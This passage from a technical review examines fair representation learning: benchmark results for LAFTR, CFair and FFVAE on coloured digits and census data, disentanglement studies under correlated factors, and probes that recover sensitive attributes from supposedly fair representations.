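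Correlation reduced accuracy much more than rarity did. In the training sets for the second and fourth columns of results, the two smallest combinations of colour and digit type contain 250 images each. These are the blue even and blue odd digits in one set, and the blue even and red odd digits in the other, where colour is correlated with digit type. The CNN was 96 per cent accurate after training on the first set and 56 per cent after training on the correlated one. Both sets have the same number of unusual examples, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference. A network can reach 99 per cent accuracy on the correlated training data from colour alone, so learning shapes can improve that accuracy only slightly.

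The colour rule from the worked example would get 50 per cent accuracy and a parity score of 0 on this test. At the stronger correlation, FFVAE came very close to those scores. CFair did no better than the MLP. LAFTR did better than both baselines, but even its best version was 30 points less accurate than with balanced colours.

LAFTR's results at the weaker correlation are the best evidence in the study that a fairness method can help. It was three or four points more accurate than the CNN and ten or eleven more than the MLP, with a higher parity score than either. It is a little unclear which baseline is the right comparison for LAFTR. Reddy and colleagues describe the encoders of LAFTR and CFair as fully connected, like the MLP's, and FFVAE's as convolutional. CFair's results follow the MLP's closely, but LAFTR's look more like the CNN's, including with rare blue digits, where the MLP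 does much worse.

In the census records, rarity lowered parity more than correlation did for some methods and less for others. The MLP's parity score was 0.97 with the balanced age range, 0.91 with the rare group (people aged 71 to 74) and 0.78 with the correlated group (people under 30). FFVAE's scores followed the same order. But CFair scored 0.85 with the rare group and 0.98 with the correlated one, and CFair-EO scored 0.96 and 0.98. Reddy and colleagues report that correlation did more harm than rarity for all models on both datasets. Their figures for CFair on Adult contradict this, though the rare-group figures come from the test set of 208 people and deserve little weight.

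CFair was also more accurate than the MLP here, but much of its lead probably has nothing to do with age. With the under-30 group, CFair got 80 per cent right and the MLP got 71 per cent. High earners make up only a quarter of the training records but half of the test records, and CFair gives extra weight to mistakes about them. CFair-EO, which drops that weighting from the task loss, got 75 per cent with the under-30 group. With the balanced age range, CFair got 82 per cent, while CFair-EO and the MLP both got 78 per cent.

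LAFTR was less accurate than the MLP on Adult in every setting. The gap was smallest with the under-30 group, where LAFTR scored 66 per cent and the MLP 71. LAFTR was already six or seven points behind with the balanced age range, and its network was much smaller because Reddy and colleagues kept the layer sizes from the original papers. Its lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles correlation.

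### The grey box

Two further sets of experiments kept the colours balanced and correlated the position of the box with the label. In the stronger version, 90 per cent of even digits and 10 per cent of odd digits had the box on the left. Reddy and colleagues trained on this data twice. The first time, they specified colour as the sensitive attribute and left the box position unflagged. The second time, they specified the box position as the sensitive attribute.

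| Method | Accuracy, colour named as sensitive | Accuracy, box named as sensitive | Parity score for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 86% | 87% | 0.76 |
| CNN | 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| CFair | 85% | 87% | 0.99 |
| FFVAE | 90% | 76% | 0.54 |
| LAFTR | 92–93% | 92–93% | 0.86–0.87 |

When colour was the sensitive attribute, parity between red and blue digits was at least 0.96 for every method, so the usual fairness scores showed no problem. But accuracy fell below its balanced level, by nine points for the MLP and CFair and by one point for FFVAE, because the networks were partly relying on the box. Reddy and colleagues point out that the fairness scores were good partly because they were measured on colour.

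The training images have the same ratios in both accuracy columns, and only the attribute given to the fairness method differs, so comparing the columns is more informative than the paper's discussion suggests. The MLP and CNN never use that attribute, so the one-point change in the MLP's accuracy is a rough measure of noise.

Training LAFTR's adversary to predict the box's position made no visible difference to accuracy. If this training had stopped the network from relying on the box, accuracy should have risen towards the 96 or 97 per cent that LAFTR reaches when the box is uninformative, but it stayed at 92 or 93 per cent. LAFTR had the same lead over the baselines when its adversary was trained to predict colour instead, so removing the box cannot explain that lead. This casts some doubt on LAFTR's lead in the colour experiments too, where there is no equivalent check.

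FFVAE's accuracy dropped from 90 to 76 per cent when the box was the sensitive attribute. A likely explanation is that an autoencoder can rebuild an image fairly well without recording a box of 16 pixels, so it may leave the box out of the code. When the box is the sensitive attribute, though, FFVAE's loss rewards the encoder for recording the box's position. The method then has to keep the position out of z, the part of the code that the classifier uses, but a probe recovered it from z every time.

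Reddy and colleagues also saw FFVAE's training become unstable when they increased the weight on its independence penalty, which conflicts with the rest of the loss when the sensitive attribute and the label correlate. Newer methods try to avoid this conflict. For example, *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate code for information shared by the label and the sensitive attribute, so neither of the other codes has to hold it.

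Reddy and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a dominant feature causes more bias than a small one. When both features had 90 per cent correlation, the difference was modest for some methods. The CNN's parity score was 0.79 for colour and 0.82 for the box, and LAFTR's was 0.85 or 0.86 for colour and 0.86 or 0.87 for the box. The difference was larger for the MLP, which scored 0.65 for colour and 0.76 for the box, and largest for CFair. The researchers did not test the box at 99 per cent correlation, where most of the effect of colour appeared.

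### What the probe recovered

Reddy and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe. For the digits, its only input was the 16 numbers of the representation. They trained it on the same skewed data as the model and tested it on the balanced test set, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Method | Colour, balanced training data | Colour, 10% and 90% | Colour, 1% and 99% | Age, balanced range |
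|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 91% | 96% | 98% | 66% |
| CNN | 56% | 85% | 100% | – |
| CFair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| FFVAE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| LAFTR | 99–100% | 94–100% | 96–99% | 52–60% |

In the first column, colour and label are unrelated, so a network has no reason to use colour, and the plain CNN discarded nearly all information about it. Surprisingly, LAFTR and CFair kept almost all of this information, although they are designed to remove it. Their predictions were still fair, with parity scores of 0.98 or 0.99.

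These high figures cannot come from the probe predicting colour from the label, because the two are unrelated on a balanced test. CFair is designed to align red and blue digits within each label class, and its 100 per cent therefore means that it failed to do so.

Low probe accuracies are less trustworthy. When 90 per cent of the training digits are red, a probe can do well in training by always predicting "red", and it will then score 50 per cent on the balanced test even if the representation contains some information about colour. The CNN's probe accuracy was exactly 50 per cent in all the rare-group experiments. A correlated training set causes a similar problem, because the probe may learn to predict colour from the label and then do badly when the two are no longer correlated. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, a 2022 paper on a different family of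 methods, gives a related reason for caution, since it measured removal with both accuracy and AUC and found very small gains with AUC.

The census results are more favourable. In the balanced age range, where both groups were equally represented, the probe was 66 per cent accurate for the MLP but only 52 to 54 per cent accurate for CFair, CFair-EO and three of the four versions of LAFTR. Reddy and colleagues suggest that age was easier to remove because it is one of 112 input features. FFVAE again left the attribute in the part of the code that should not contain it. However, Reddy and colleagues used a small probe, and Cerrato and colleagues later found sensitive information in supposedly fair representations by searching over many stronger probes.

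The probe figures are also ambiguous, because Reddy and colleagues report the best value over all hyperparameter settings for each measure but don't specify whether the best probe accuracy is the highest or the lowest. If it is the lowest, LAFTR's 99 per cent means that no setting came close to removing colour. If it is the highest, it means only that at least one setting failed, and the baselines had fewer chances to produce a high figure because they had fewer settings.

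Adversarial training may leave colour in the representation because the encoder can defeat its current adversary without removing any information, though the benchmark did not test this explanation. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 for red digits and 0 for blue ones, and the adversary learns this code. The encoder can then make the adversary wrong about every digit by swapping the two numbers. The adversary learns the new code, and the encoder swaps them again. A probe trained afterwards recovers colour perfectly because the output still separates red from blue.

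Predictions became fairer even though the information was still there. Reddy and colleagues hypothesise that this is mainly because the methods' loss functions balance the groups, as LAFTR's does with its group averages.

Later work with the same dataset makes this plausible. In *FairIF*, Wang, Wu and He (2022) reweighted the training examples without removing anything from the representation. They trained a network normally, then used a small validation set with group labels to estimate how giving each example more weight would change each group's true positive and true negative rates. They then chose weights to close the gaps between groups and retrained. This reduced unfairness on CI-MNIST whether they had created it with unequal group sizes, unequal class sizes or different class shares within groups.

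Balancing can make predictions fairer by itself, but this doesn't show that balancing is what helped LAFTR. LAFTR's task loss weights every example equally, and its group averages affect the encoder only through the adversary. Comparing LAFTR with a reweighted CNN, or with a version whose adversary receives random group labels, would have tested the hypothesis directly.

### More data and merged methods

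A rare group might cause problems because it is a small fraction of the data or because it has too few examples to learn from. To separate these two explanations, Reddy and colleagues held the blue share at 0.1 per cent and made the whole training set 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. This raised the number of blue digits from 50 to as many as 50,000, the size of the original training set. MNIST has far too few digits for this, so the larger sets presumably reuse images.

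| Size of training set | Blue digits | CNN, accuracy on blue | LAFTR, accuracy on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 88% | 89% |
| 10 times | 500 | 95% | 83% |
| 100 times | 5,000 | 82% | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 50,000 | 82% | 93% |

They conclude that LAFTR's main problem was scarcity, since it improved with more data, and that the CNN's was imbalance, since more data did not help it. The figures are too erratic to support much of this. LAFTR got worse at first and passed its starting point only with the largest set. The CNN gained seven points from the first increase and then lost thirteen. It is odd that a network would do worse with 5,000 blue digits than with 500 at the same ratio, and the drop may reflect how training ran on very large datasets more than any property of imbalance. They also tested only one version of LAFTR here.

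In another experiment on the census data, Reddy and colleagues added either LAFTR's parity penalty or CFair's two adversaries to FFVAE's loss, applied to z. FFVAE with LAFTR improved parity by 9.63 per cent and equalised odds by 10.53 per cent on average, but accuracy fell by 12.66 per cent. FFVAE with CFair improved parity by 5.83 per cent and equalised odds by 5.98 per cent, and accuracy rose by 1.15 per cent.

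One can reproduce both accuracy percentages exactly from the appendix tables by calculating the merged model's relative change from each of its two original methods in each of the five age ranges, then averaging the ten results. FFVAE merged with LAFTR had an average accuracy of 59 per cent, compared with 67 for FFVAE alone and 68 for LAFTR alone, a fall of between eight and nine percentage points. For FFVAE with CFair, the small average gain combines a large improvement on FFVAE with a clear loss against CFair. The merged model's average accuracy was about 74 per cent, almost seven points below CFair's 80.

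Some of the models that scored well on fairness were also too inaccurate to be useful. With people aged 38 to 59 as the disadvantaged group, FFVAE with LAFTR had a perfect score on every fairness measure but was right only 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The combined models also still encoded the age group, which the probe recovered with at least 92 per cent accuracy in all but one case, where its accuracy was 79 per cent.

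### Best results from different models

Reddy and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, and averaged the results. Almost all the methods varied noticeably between seeds in at least some experiments, though LAFTR was steadier than the rest. Three runs are enough to show that seeds matter, but only roughly how much, so differences of a point or two between methods mean very little. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that comparing methods in a single setup can unfairly favour some of them, because results depend on seeds, hyperparameters and the choice of features.

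A bigger problem is that they chose hyperparameters using the test set, taking the best result for each measure separately after averaging over seeds. They acknowledge that this favours the models, and defend it as a way to show that bias remains even in each method's best results. They tried five fairness weights each for LAFTR and CFair, and nine combinations of two weights for FFVAE. The baselines had no fairness weight, so they had fewer chances of a lucky result.

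Choosing a model on the test set also uses information that a user would not have. Someone with only the correlated training data would probably pick the model with the highest validation accuracy, and when 99 per cent of the digits follow the colour rule, that favours models which rely on colour. Choosing as Reddy and colleagues did requires a balanced dataset with group labels.

And because each measure has its own winner, the figures in one row may describe several different models. CFair's results with 0.1 per cent blue digits are a striking example. Its equalised odds score is 0.94, far above the MLP's 0.59, which looks like a great success. But its parity score is only 0.66, and no single model can combine the two. On a balanced test, each group's rate of positive predictions is the average of its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so

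Parity gap ≤ ½ × (true positive rate gap + false positive rate gap)

The parity score can therefore never be lower than the equalised odds score of the same model. If the best parity score in any setting was 0.66, no setting can have had an equalised odds score above 0.66. The 0.94 is the average of 0.95 for false positive rates and 0.93 for true positive rates, which most likely come from two different models. Two badly biased models could have produced these scores. One could have called most blue digits odd, giving blue and red digits similar false positive rates, and the other could have called most blue digits even, giving the two colours similar true positive rates.

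The same caution applies to CFair's parity score of 0.99 for the grey box, because the table does not show whether the fairest version of CFair was also the one that got 87 per cent of the digits right.

All this favours the methods, so their failures are more convincing than their successes. At 99 per cent correlation, no method exceeded 67 per cent accuracy at any fairness weight, even when the test set could be used to choose the weight. But the use of colour puts the methods at a disadvantage, since it fills most of each image and Reddy and colleagues chose it for being difficult to remove. Tan and colleagues caution that datasets such as coloured digits may be too simple to reflect the real difficulties of fairness. A method that fails on a bright blue background could still work on a subtler attribute, as the results for age tentatively suggest.

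### How a later benchmark reported the findings

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) review earlier benchmarks in an appendix to *MEDFAIR*, their benchmark of fairness methods on medical images. They write that Reddy and colleagues tested methods on tabular and synthetic data and found that the methods "can successfully remove spurious correlation".

Reddy and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They report that models become more biased as the correlation between the attribute and the label grows, and that the fairness methods can rely on such correlations too. They also found that sensitive information stays in the representations, and warn that using these representations for another task can still lead to biased treatment.

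The misreading may have started with one sentence in their introduction. After stating that the methods do not completely remove sensitive information, they add that the methods "successfully reduce the bias in their results" by balancing subgroups. Reducing bias in predictions is a weaker claim than removing a spurious correlation, but a one-line summary could easily report the first as the second.

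The data support the weaker claim, and only for some methods. At 90 per cent correlation, the CNN lost eight points of accuracy relative to balanced colours and LAFTR lost four or five, so LAFTR avoided roughly half of the loss if the CNN is the right comparison. CFair avoided hardly any of the MLP's loss, and FFVAE did worse than either baseline. At 99 per cent correlation, every method still made most of its predictions by colour. CFair made predictions equal across box positions but was no more accurate than the MLP. On the census data, CFair-EO combined a high parity score with a four-point gain over the MLP when the group was people under 30. This supports the optimistic reading, subject to the doubts about model selection.

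Tan and colleagues describe the study more neutrally, as highlighting trade-offs between fairness metrics. This is also slightly inaccurate, because choosing a different model for each measure hides the trade-offs that using a single model would involve.

The error in *MEDFAIR* matters because it makes the two benchmarks seem to disagree. Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than plain training on medical images. In the earlier study, most of the methods had already failed on toy data once the correlation was strong, but the summary in *MEDFAIR* makes them appear to work on toy data and fail on real scans.

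## Disentanglement studies on computer-generated scenes

FFVAE, which did worse than plain training on the correlated digits, learns from labels of the sensitive attribute. These labels are often unavailable, either for privacy reasons or because nobody knew in advance which attribute would matter. In unsupervised disentanglement, researchers try to train an encoder without labels to put each property of an image into its own coordinate. If this worked, a classifier trained later could ignore the coordinates its task doesn't need, including the sensitive one.

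Researchers test this idea mainly on computer-generated scenes, where they know every property, or factor of variation. In Shapes3D, for example, each image shows one object in a room, and the factors include the object's colour, its size and the viewing angle.

### A sensitive factor that nobody observes

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues used 12,600 models trained on seven image datasets for an earlier study. All were VAEs trained without labels, with objectives modified to encourage disentanglement. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the code can carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, as FFVAE does, and the two versions of DIP-VAE push the codes towards a distribution with independent parts.

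Locatello and colleagues then trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to predict one factor from each model's codes, using 10,000 labelled examples. They took every possible pair of factors as target and sensitive factor, which gave more than 90,000 predictors. The sensitive factor played no part in training, and they used it only afterwards to measure fairness:

Unfairness = average over all values a of TV( P(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | A = a) )

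TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of an equally large group receive positive predictions. The overall rate is 55 per cent and each group is 15 points away from it, so the unfairness score is 0.15. For two groups of equal size, the score is half the demographic parity gap.

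Unfairness, averaged over a representation's prediction tasks, reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven datasets. These values are large because every target was independent of every sensitive factor, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have scored zero.

### Why a perfect classifier can still violate parity

Some of this unfairness may come from classifiers that learned badly. But Locatello and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier, meaning one that gives each label its true probability given the image, can violate demographic parity when the image mixes the two factors.

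Their counterexample is an image with a single value, x = min(y, a), which is 1 only if the target y and the sensitive factor a are both 1. It is like a photograph in which an object is visible only if it is present and the light is on. Suppose the object is present half the time and the light is independently on half the time. If the object is visible, it is certainly present. If the picture is blank, the probability that the object is present is one third, because three equally likely situations give a blank picture and the object is there in only one of them.

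When the light is off, the picture is always blank, so the classifier predicts "present" a third of the time. When the light is on, half the pictures show the object and half are blank, so it predicts "present" at a rate of ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. The parity gap is ⅓, even though the light has nothing to do with whether the object is present.

No representation can solve this case. Parity would require the classifier to predict "present" equally often for blank pictures and for pictures that show the object, so its predictions could not depend on the image. The argument for disentanglement applies to richer images, from which an encoder can recover both factors. If each factor has its own coordinate, the sensitive one is independent of the label, and the best classifier can predict the label without it.

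### Disentanglement scores and fairness

To find out whether more disentangled representations were fairer, Locatello and colleagues compared unfairness with six existing scores, all of which require the true factors:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How well a linear classifier can tell which factor the researchers held fixed in a set of images |
| FactorVAE | The same, using a majority vote based on how much each coordinate varies |
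| Mutual information gap (MIG) | For each factor, the gap between the two coordinates that carry the most information about it |
| SAP | A similar gap, based on prediction errors |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate carries information about at most one factor |
| DCI disentanglement | Whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor |

Every score except Modularity was consistently correlated with lower unfairness, and DCI had the strongest correlation. But the more disentangled representations also gave more accurate predictions, which could explain the link. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's scores by subtracting the average for the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlation weakened but mostly remained, except for DCI, MIG and SAP on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D. The researchers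 also warn that a different collection of models might show a different pattern.

They then tried choosing a model by accuracy alone, which needs no sensitive labels. The classifier with the highest test accuracy was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time.

This shortcut probably depends on the factors being independent. If they are, a classifier that is always right also satisfies parity, so accuracy and fairness tend to improve together. When the factors are correlated, as in the worked example with coloured digits, choosing a model by its accuracy on test data from the same distribution can select the less fair one.

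The study's most important limit is that the target and sensitive factor were independent by construction, so there was no spurious correlation for any model to remove. The results concern unequal predictions that arise because an image mixes unrelated factors. Locatello and colleagues left dependent factors to later work.

### Training on correlated factors

Several of the same researchers took up that question. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, of which 2,880 were unsupervised and used the same six methods. They made five datasets from Shapes3D, dSprites (simple two-dimensional shapes) and MPI3D (images of a robot arm), and correlated one pair of factors in each. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, they sampled training images with probability

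P(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ² )

A smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, a combination of opposite extremes, such as the smallest object seen from the largest angle, is about four millionths as likely as a matching combination. At σ = 0.7, it is about a third as likely. All other factors varied independently.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a VAE can fit correlated data as well as possible only if its code is entangled. A standard VAE assumes that the parts of its code are independent. If size and angle each had their own coordinate, the model would therefore generate combinations of the two that are missing from the data, and it would fit the data worse than a model that mixed them.

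The trained networks behaved much as the proof suggests. When size and angle were strongly correlated, one coordinate typically followed their shared trend and another captured deviations from it. Träuble and colleagues measured this with a pairwise entanglement score, based on how useful each coordinate is for predicting each factor. A higher score means two factors are harder to separate because they share coordinates.

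| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
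| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and rather small on the other two datasets, where the models were worse at separating even the uncorrelated factors. Penalising total correlation didn't prevent the effect. For object size and angle, β-TCVAE scored 0.05 without correlation, better than the average of 0.08, but 0.41 at the strongest correlation, worse than the average of 0.38.

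When one of the correlated factors was the target and the other was sensitive, predictions also became less fair as the correlation grew stronger.

The standard disentanglement scores almost entirely missed this problem. None showed a clear trend as the correlation changed, which Träuble and colleagues attribute partly to averaging over many factors. When they recalculated the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly revealed the problem. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar result on Shapes3D. β-VAE's median DCI score on uncorrelated test images was 70.7 out of 100 after training without correlation and 71.6 after training with one strongly correlated pair. It fell to 37.1 only when three pairs were correlated. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the one pair that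 matters for fairness is disentangled.

### Repairs with a few labels or paired images

The entangled models still encoded both size and angle, but not in separate coordinates. Träuble and colleagues gave one of these models scenes whose combination of size and angle had practically zero probability in training, and it reconstructed them well. Its codes for these scenes also extended the grid that the codes for the training images formed.

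This made it possible to correct the entanglement with few labelled images. They identified the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression from these to the true size and angle, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. At σ = 0.2, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

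Linear regression fails when the mixture involves more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. For those cases, the study used a small neural network and 1,000 labelled images drawn without the correlation. The score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle fell only from 0.25 to 0.20. Like last-layer retraining, this repair works only if the encoder has already learned both factors, and it requires labels for the sensitive one.

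Another approach needs no labels but needs pairs of images that differ in a single factor. During training, the method estimates which coordinates the two images share and averages them. Models trained this way often had perfect DCI scores at every correlation strength, even though the pairs followed the correlation. Their unfairness was much lower and occasionally zero. An accurate predictor could not reach zero on test images that kept the correlation, because the base rates would differ. The zero scores therefore suggest that the test images lacked the correlation and that the unsupervised models were unfair because their codes mixed factors.

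Neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm can provide such pairs. Pairs for people would probably be much harder to obtain, since nobody can photograph the same patient with a different sex. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that changing a sensitive attribute while holding everything else fixed may be impossible.

### Asking for less than independence

If correlated factors make independence the wrong target, a method could impose a weaker condition. Roth and colleagues require only that every combination of coordinate values be possible, however rare. For each pair of coordinates, their penalty forms every combination of the values in a batch and measures how far the most isolated combination is from the nearest real example.

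For the coloured digits with the 10 and 90 per cent split, a code with separate coordinates for colour and shape should incur little penalty, because some even digits are blue. A total-correlation term would penalise the same code. This advantage shrinks as the correlation grows. With the 1 and 99 per cent split, about half of all batches of 128 images contain no blue even digit, and on those batches the ideal code would incur a penalty here as well.

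Adding this penalty to β-VAE raised its DCI score on Shapes3D from 70.7 to 91.2 without correlation, and from 37.1 to 47.9 with three correlated pairs. Even with the penalty, correlation cut the score almost in half. Roth and colleagues also trained predictors of the true factors and tested them on data with different correlations. The penalty improved the predictors' performance by up to 28 per cent, and helped most when the correlations changed most.

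*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a much smaller drop on the same kind of test. Its training objective rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images, and it has no independence penalty. DCI was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. However, each setting used only three seeds, and the score is again an average over all factors, which can hide entanglement in the correlated ones.

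An earlier result showed that unsupervised disentanglement can't be guaranteed without further assumptions, because many different codes fit the same images equally well. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that it is possible even for dependent factors if all combinations of values can occur, each factor changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others, and some technical conditions hold. This is compatible with the proof by Träuble and colleagues, which applies to models that assume independent codes. It is doubtful whether sensitive attributes meet the right-angle condition, since age and sex, for example, affect many of the same features of a face.

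Correlation also makes it harder to say what a disentangled code should look like, because in the correlated digits even a coordinate that records only whether a digit is even carries information about its colour. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, constructed perfectly disentangled codes for dependent factors and found that the FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and Modularity scores all fell short of their maximum. They propose measuring minimality instead, the share of a coordinate's information that concerns its own factor:

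Minimality = I(Z_j; Y_i) / I(Z_j; X)

The evenness coordinate has a minimality of 1 because it encodes only evenness. By this definition, a code can be perfectly disentangled even when a probe recovers the sensitive attribute from it well above chance, so disentanglement is not enough for someone who needs demographic parity.

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, directly tested whether a classifier does better once the correlation has gone, which none of these scores measures. They used supervised methods with labels for both attributes. One task was again to classify coloured digits as even or odd, with the correlation between colour and label reversed in the test set. Plain training was 79 per cent accurate. Methods that make the representation independent of colour did far worse, with 57 per cent for an MMD penalty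 and 58 per cent for adversarial training. Making the representation independent of colour within each label class, the idea behind CFair, gave 59 per cent, and the penalty from Roth and colleagues gave 67 per cent.

Hu and Chen attribute this to correlations within each class. Suppose most 8s are red and most 4s are blue. A representation can then be independent of colour among even digits only if it blurs the difference between 8s and 4s, and that difference helps to distinguish both from odd digits. Their own method sorts each class into clusters during training and requires independence only within a cluster, which gave 85 per cent. The test suits their method because they built correlations between individual digits and colour into the data. But such correlations could easily occur in real data, and with them present, the standard independence penalties scored about 20 points lower than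 plain training.

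## Attempts to recover the sensitive attribute from supposedly fair representations

Reddy and colleagues' small probe recovered colour from nearly every representation of the digits, but for several representations of the census records it predicted age little better than chance. Either the methods had removed age from those representations or the probe was too weak to recover it.

A probe is only one classifier, and a better one may exist, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on what a representation reveals. With two groups, this has a direct meaning for fairness. A vendor can turn a probe into a classifier by giving a positive prediction to everyone whom the probe assigns to group 1. That classifier has

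Demographic parity gap = 2 × balanced accuracy of the probe − 1

A probe with a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent therefore proves that a classifier using the representation could have a gap of 0.2, but the largest possible gap could be much larger. The same formula, applied to the best possible probe, gives LAFTR's upper limit on the gap for every classifier that uses Z, but nobody knows how to find that probe for an ordinary neural network.

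The adversary used in training can be a particularly misleading probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the task label gave no clue to the tweeter's race, gender or age, and a guess at any of these would be right half the time. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict race from the same tweets. It reached 56.0 per cent on those tweets and 59.7 per cent on tweets the encoder had never seen.

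| Task and attribute | New classifier, after plain training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the sensitive information, but very little of the information about gender and age. Larger adversaries, heavier adversarial weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks that predict age, where even a logistic regression recovered a considerable amount of the sensitive information after adversarial training.

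Probes can also overstate how much a representation reveals about the sensitive attribute. Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, argue that a small network can find chance correlations between a high-dimensional representation and an unrelated attribute. Testing on held-out data removes most of this problem. They prefer to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the attribute and divide it by the attribute's entropy, but their estimate is also a lower bound, because it is the best value that one trained network can reach.

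### An automated search for better probes

Cerrato and colleagues replaced the single probe with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many kinds of model and settings and keeps the best. Their testing library, EvalFRL, repeats the following steps 15 times for each combination of method and dataset:

1. It splits the data at random, with two thirds for training and one third for testing.
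2. It draws 100 random combinations of hyperparameters and picks the one that best predicts the label in three-fold cross-validation, with the fairness weight γ at 0.
3. It retrains the model from scratch at 11 fairness weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
4. It takes the representation from the second-to-last layer of each model, runs AutoML on the training part to predict the sensitive attribute, and scores the result on the test part.

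The study uses 720 splits across eight methods and six datasets. Each split needs 300 cross-validation fits and 11 retrained models, which account for nearly all of the study's roughly 225,000 model fits. The 110,000 AutoML fits cover 7,920 representations, or about 14 probes for each. This is a much harder test than probing with one small network, but it still gives only a lower bound on how much of the sensitive attribute can be recovered.

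The datasets were Adult, COMPAS (criminal reoffending, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute), bank marketing, German credit, and census records from Alaska and Hawaii. Cerrato and colleagues chose those two states because AutoML predicted race from the raw columns much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

| Method | How it works | Representation | Recovery at high fairness weights |
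|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Mutual-information penalty on binary units | Random bits | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, without random sampling | Quantised (few possible values) | Near chance |
| VFAE | Variational autoencoder with MMD penalty | Random | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Variational autoencoder with mutual-information penalty | Random | Near chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversarial training | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
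| DeepDomainConfusion | MMD penalty | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Collects the attribute in one number and sets it to zero | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| LFR | Prototypes | Deterministic in the software they used | Often well above chance |

On most datasets, the methods made similar trade-offs between accuracy and equality in their predictions, and a higher fairness weight made the predictions more equal. The adversarial method did best on COMPAS, where its predictions were mostly fair at higher weights, but AutoML could still recover ethnicity from its representations.

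Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the final classifier may simply be weak. When the attribute and the label correlate, a classifier that predicts the label badly also tends to treat the groups alike. Equal predictions can also come from a good classifier that ignores the information about the attribute in the representation. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that an attacker could guess gender far more accurately from the representation than from the predictions on CelebA photographs, with smiling as the label. Their fairness method, which trains on blends of examples, cut the equalised odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 per cent and raised accuracy. An attacker who saw only the predictions guessed gender correctly 56.5 per cent of the time before the intervention and 47.5 per cent after it. The attacker's accuracy from the representation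 fell only from 83.4 to 82.9 per cent.

Several things make the division between the two halves of the table less clean than it looks. Step 2 chooses hyperparameters for accuracy alone, so nobody tuned the adversary to remove the sensitive attribute, and adversarial training is sensitive to tuning. Deterministic methods generally predicted the label more accurately and varied less between runs, so the other methods may have brought recovery of the sensitive attribute close to chance partly by discarding information useful for predicting the label. Two of the four successful methods were Cerrato and colleagues' own, but so was NVP, which failed. LFR's result is not evidence against the original idea of giving a vendor one randomly drawn prototype per person, because the software returned continuous numbers that were the same on every call.

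### Does the theorem explain the leaks?

Cerrato and colleagues expected this division because of their theorem about deterministic networks. Its exact condition is that the activation functions are one-to-one, in which case, they state, for every layer i

I(Zⁱ; A) = I(X; A)

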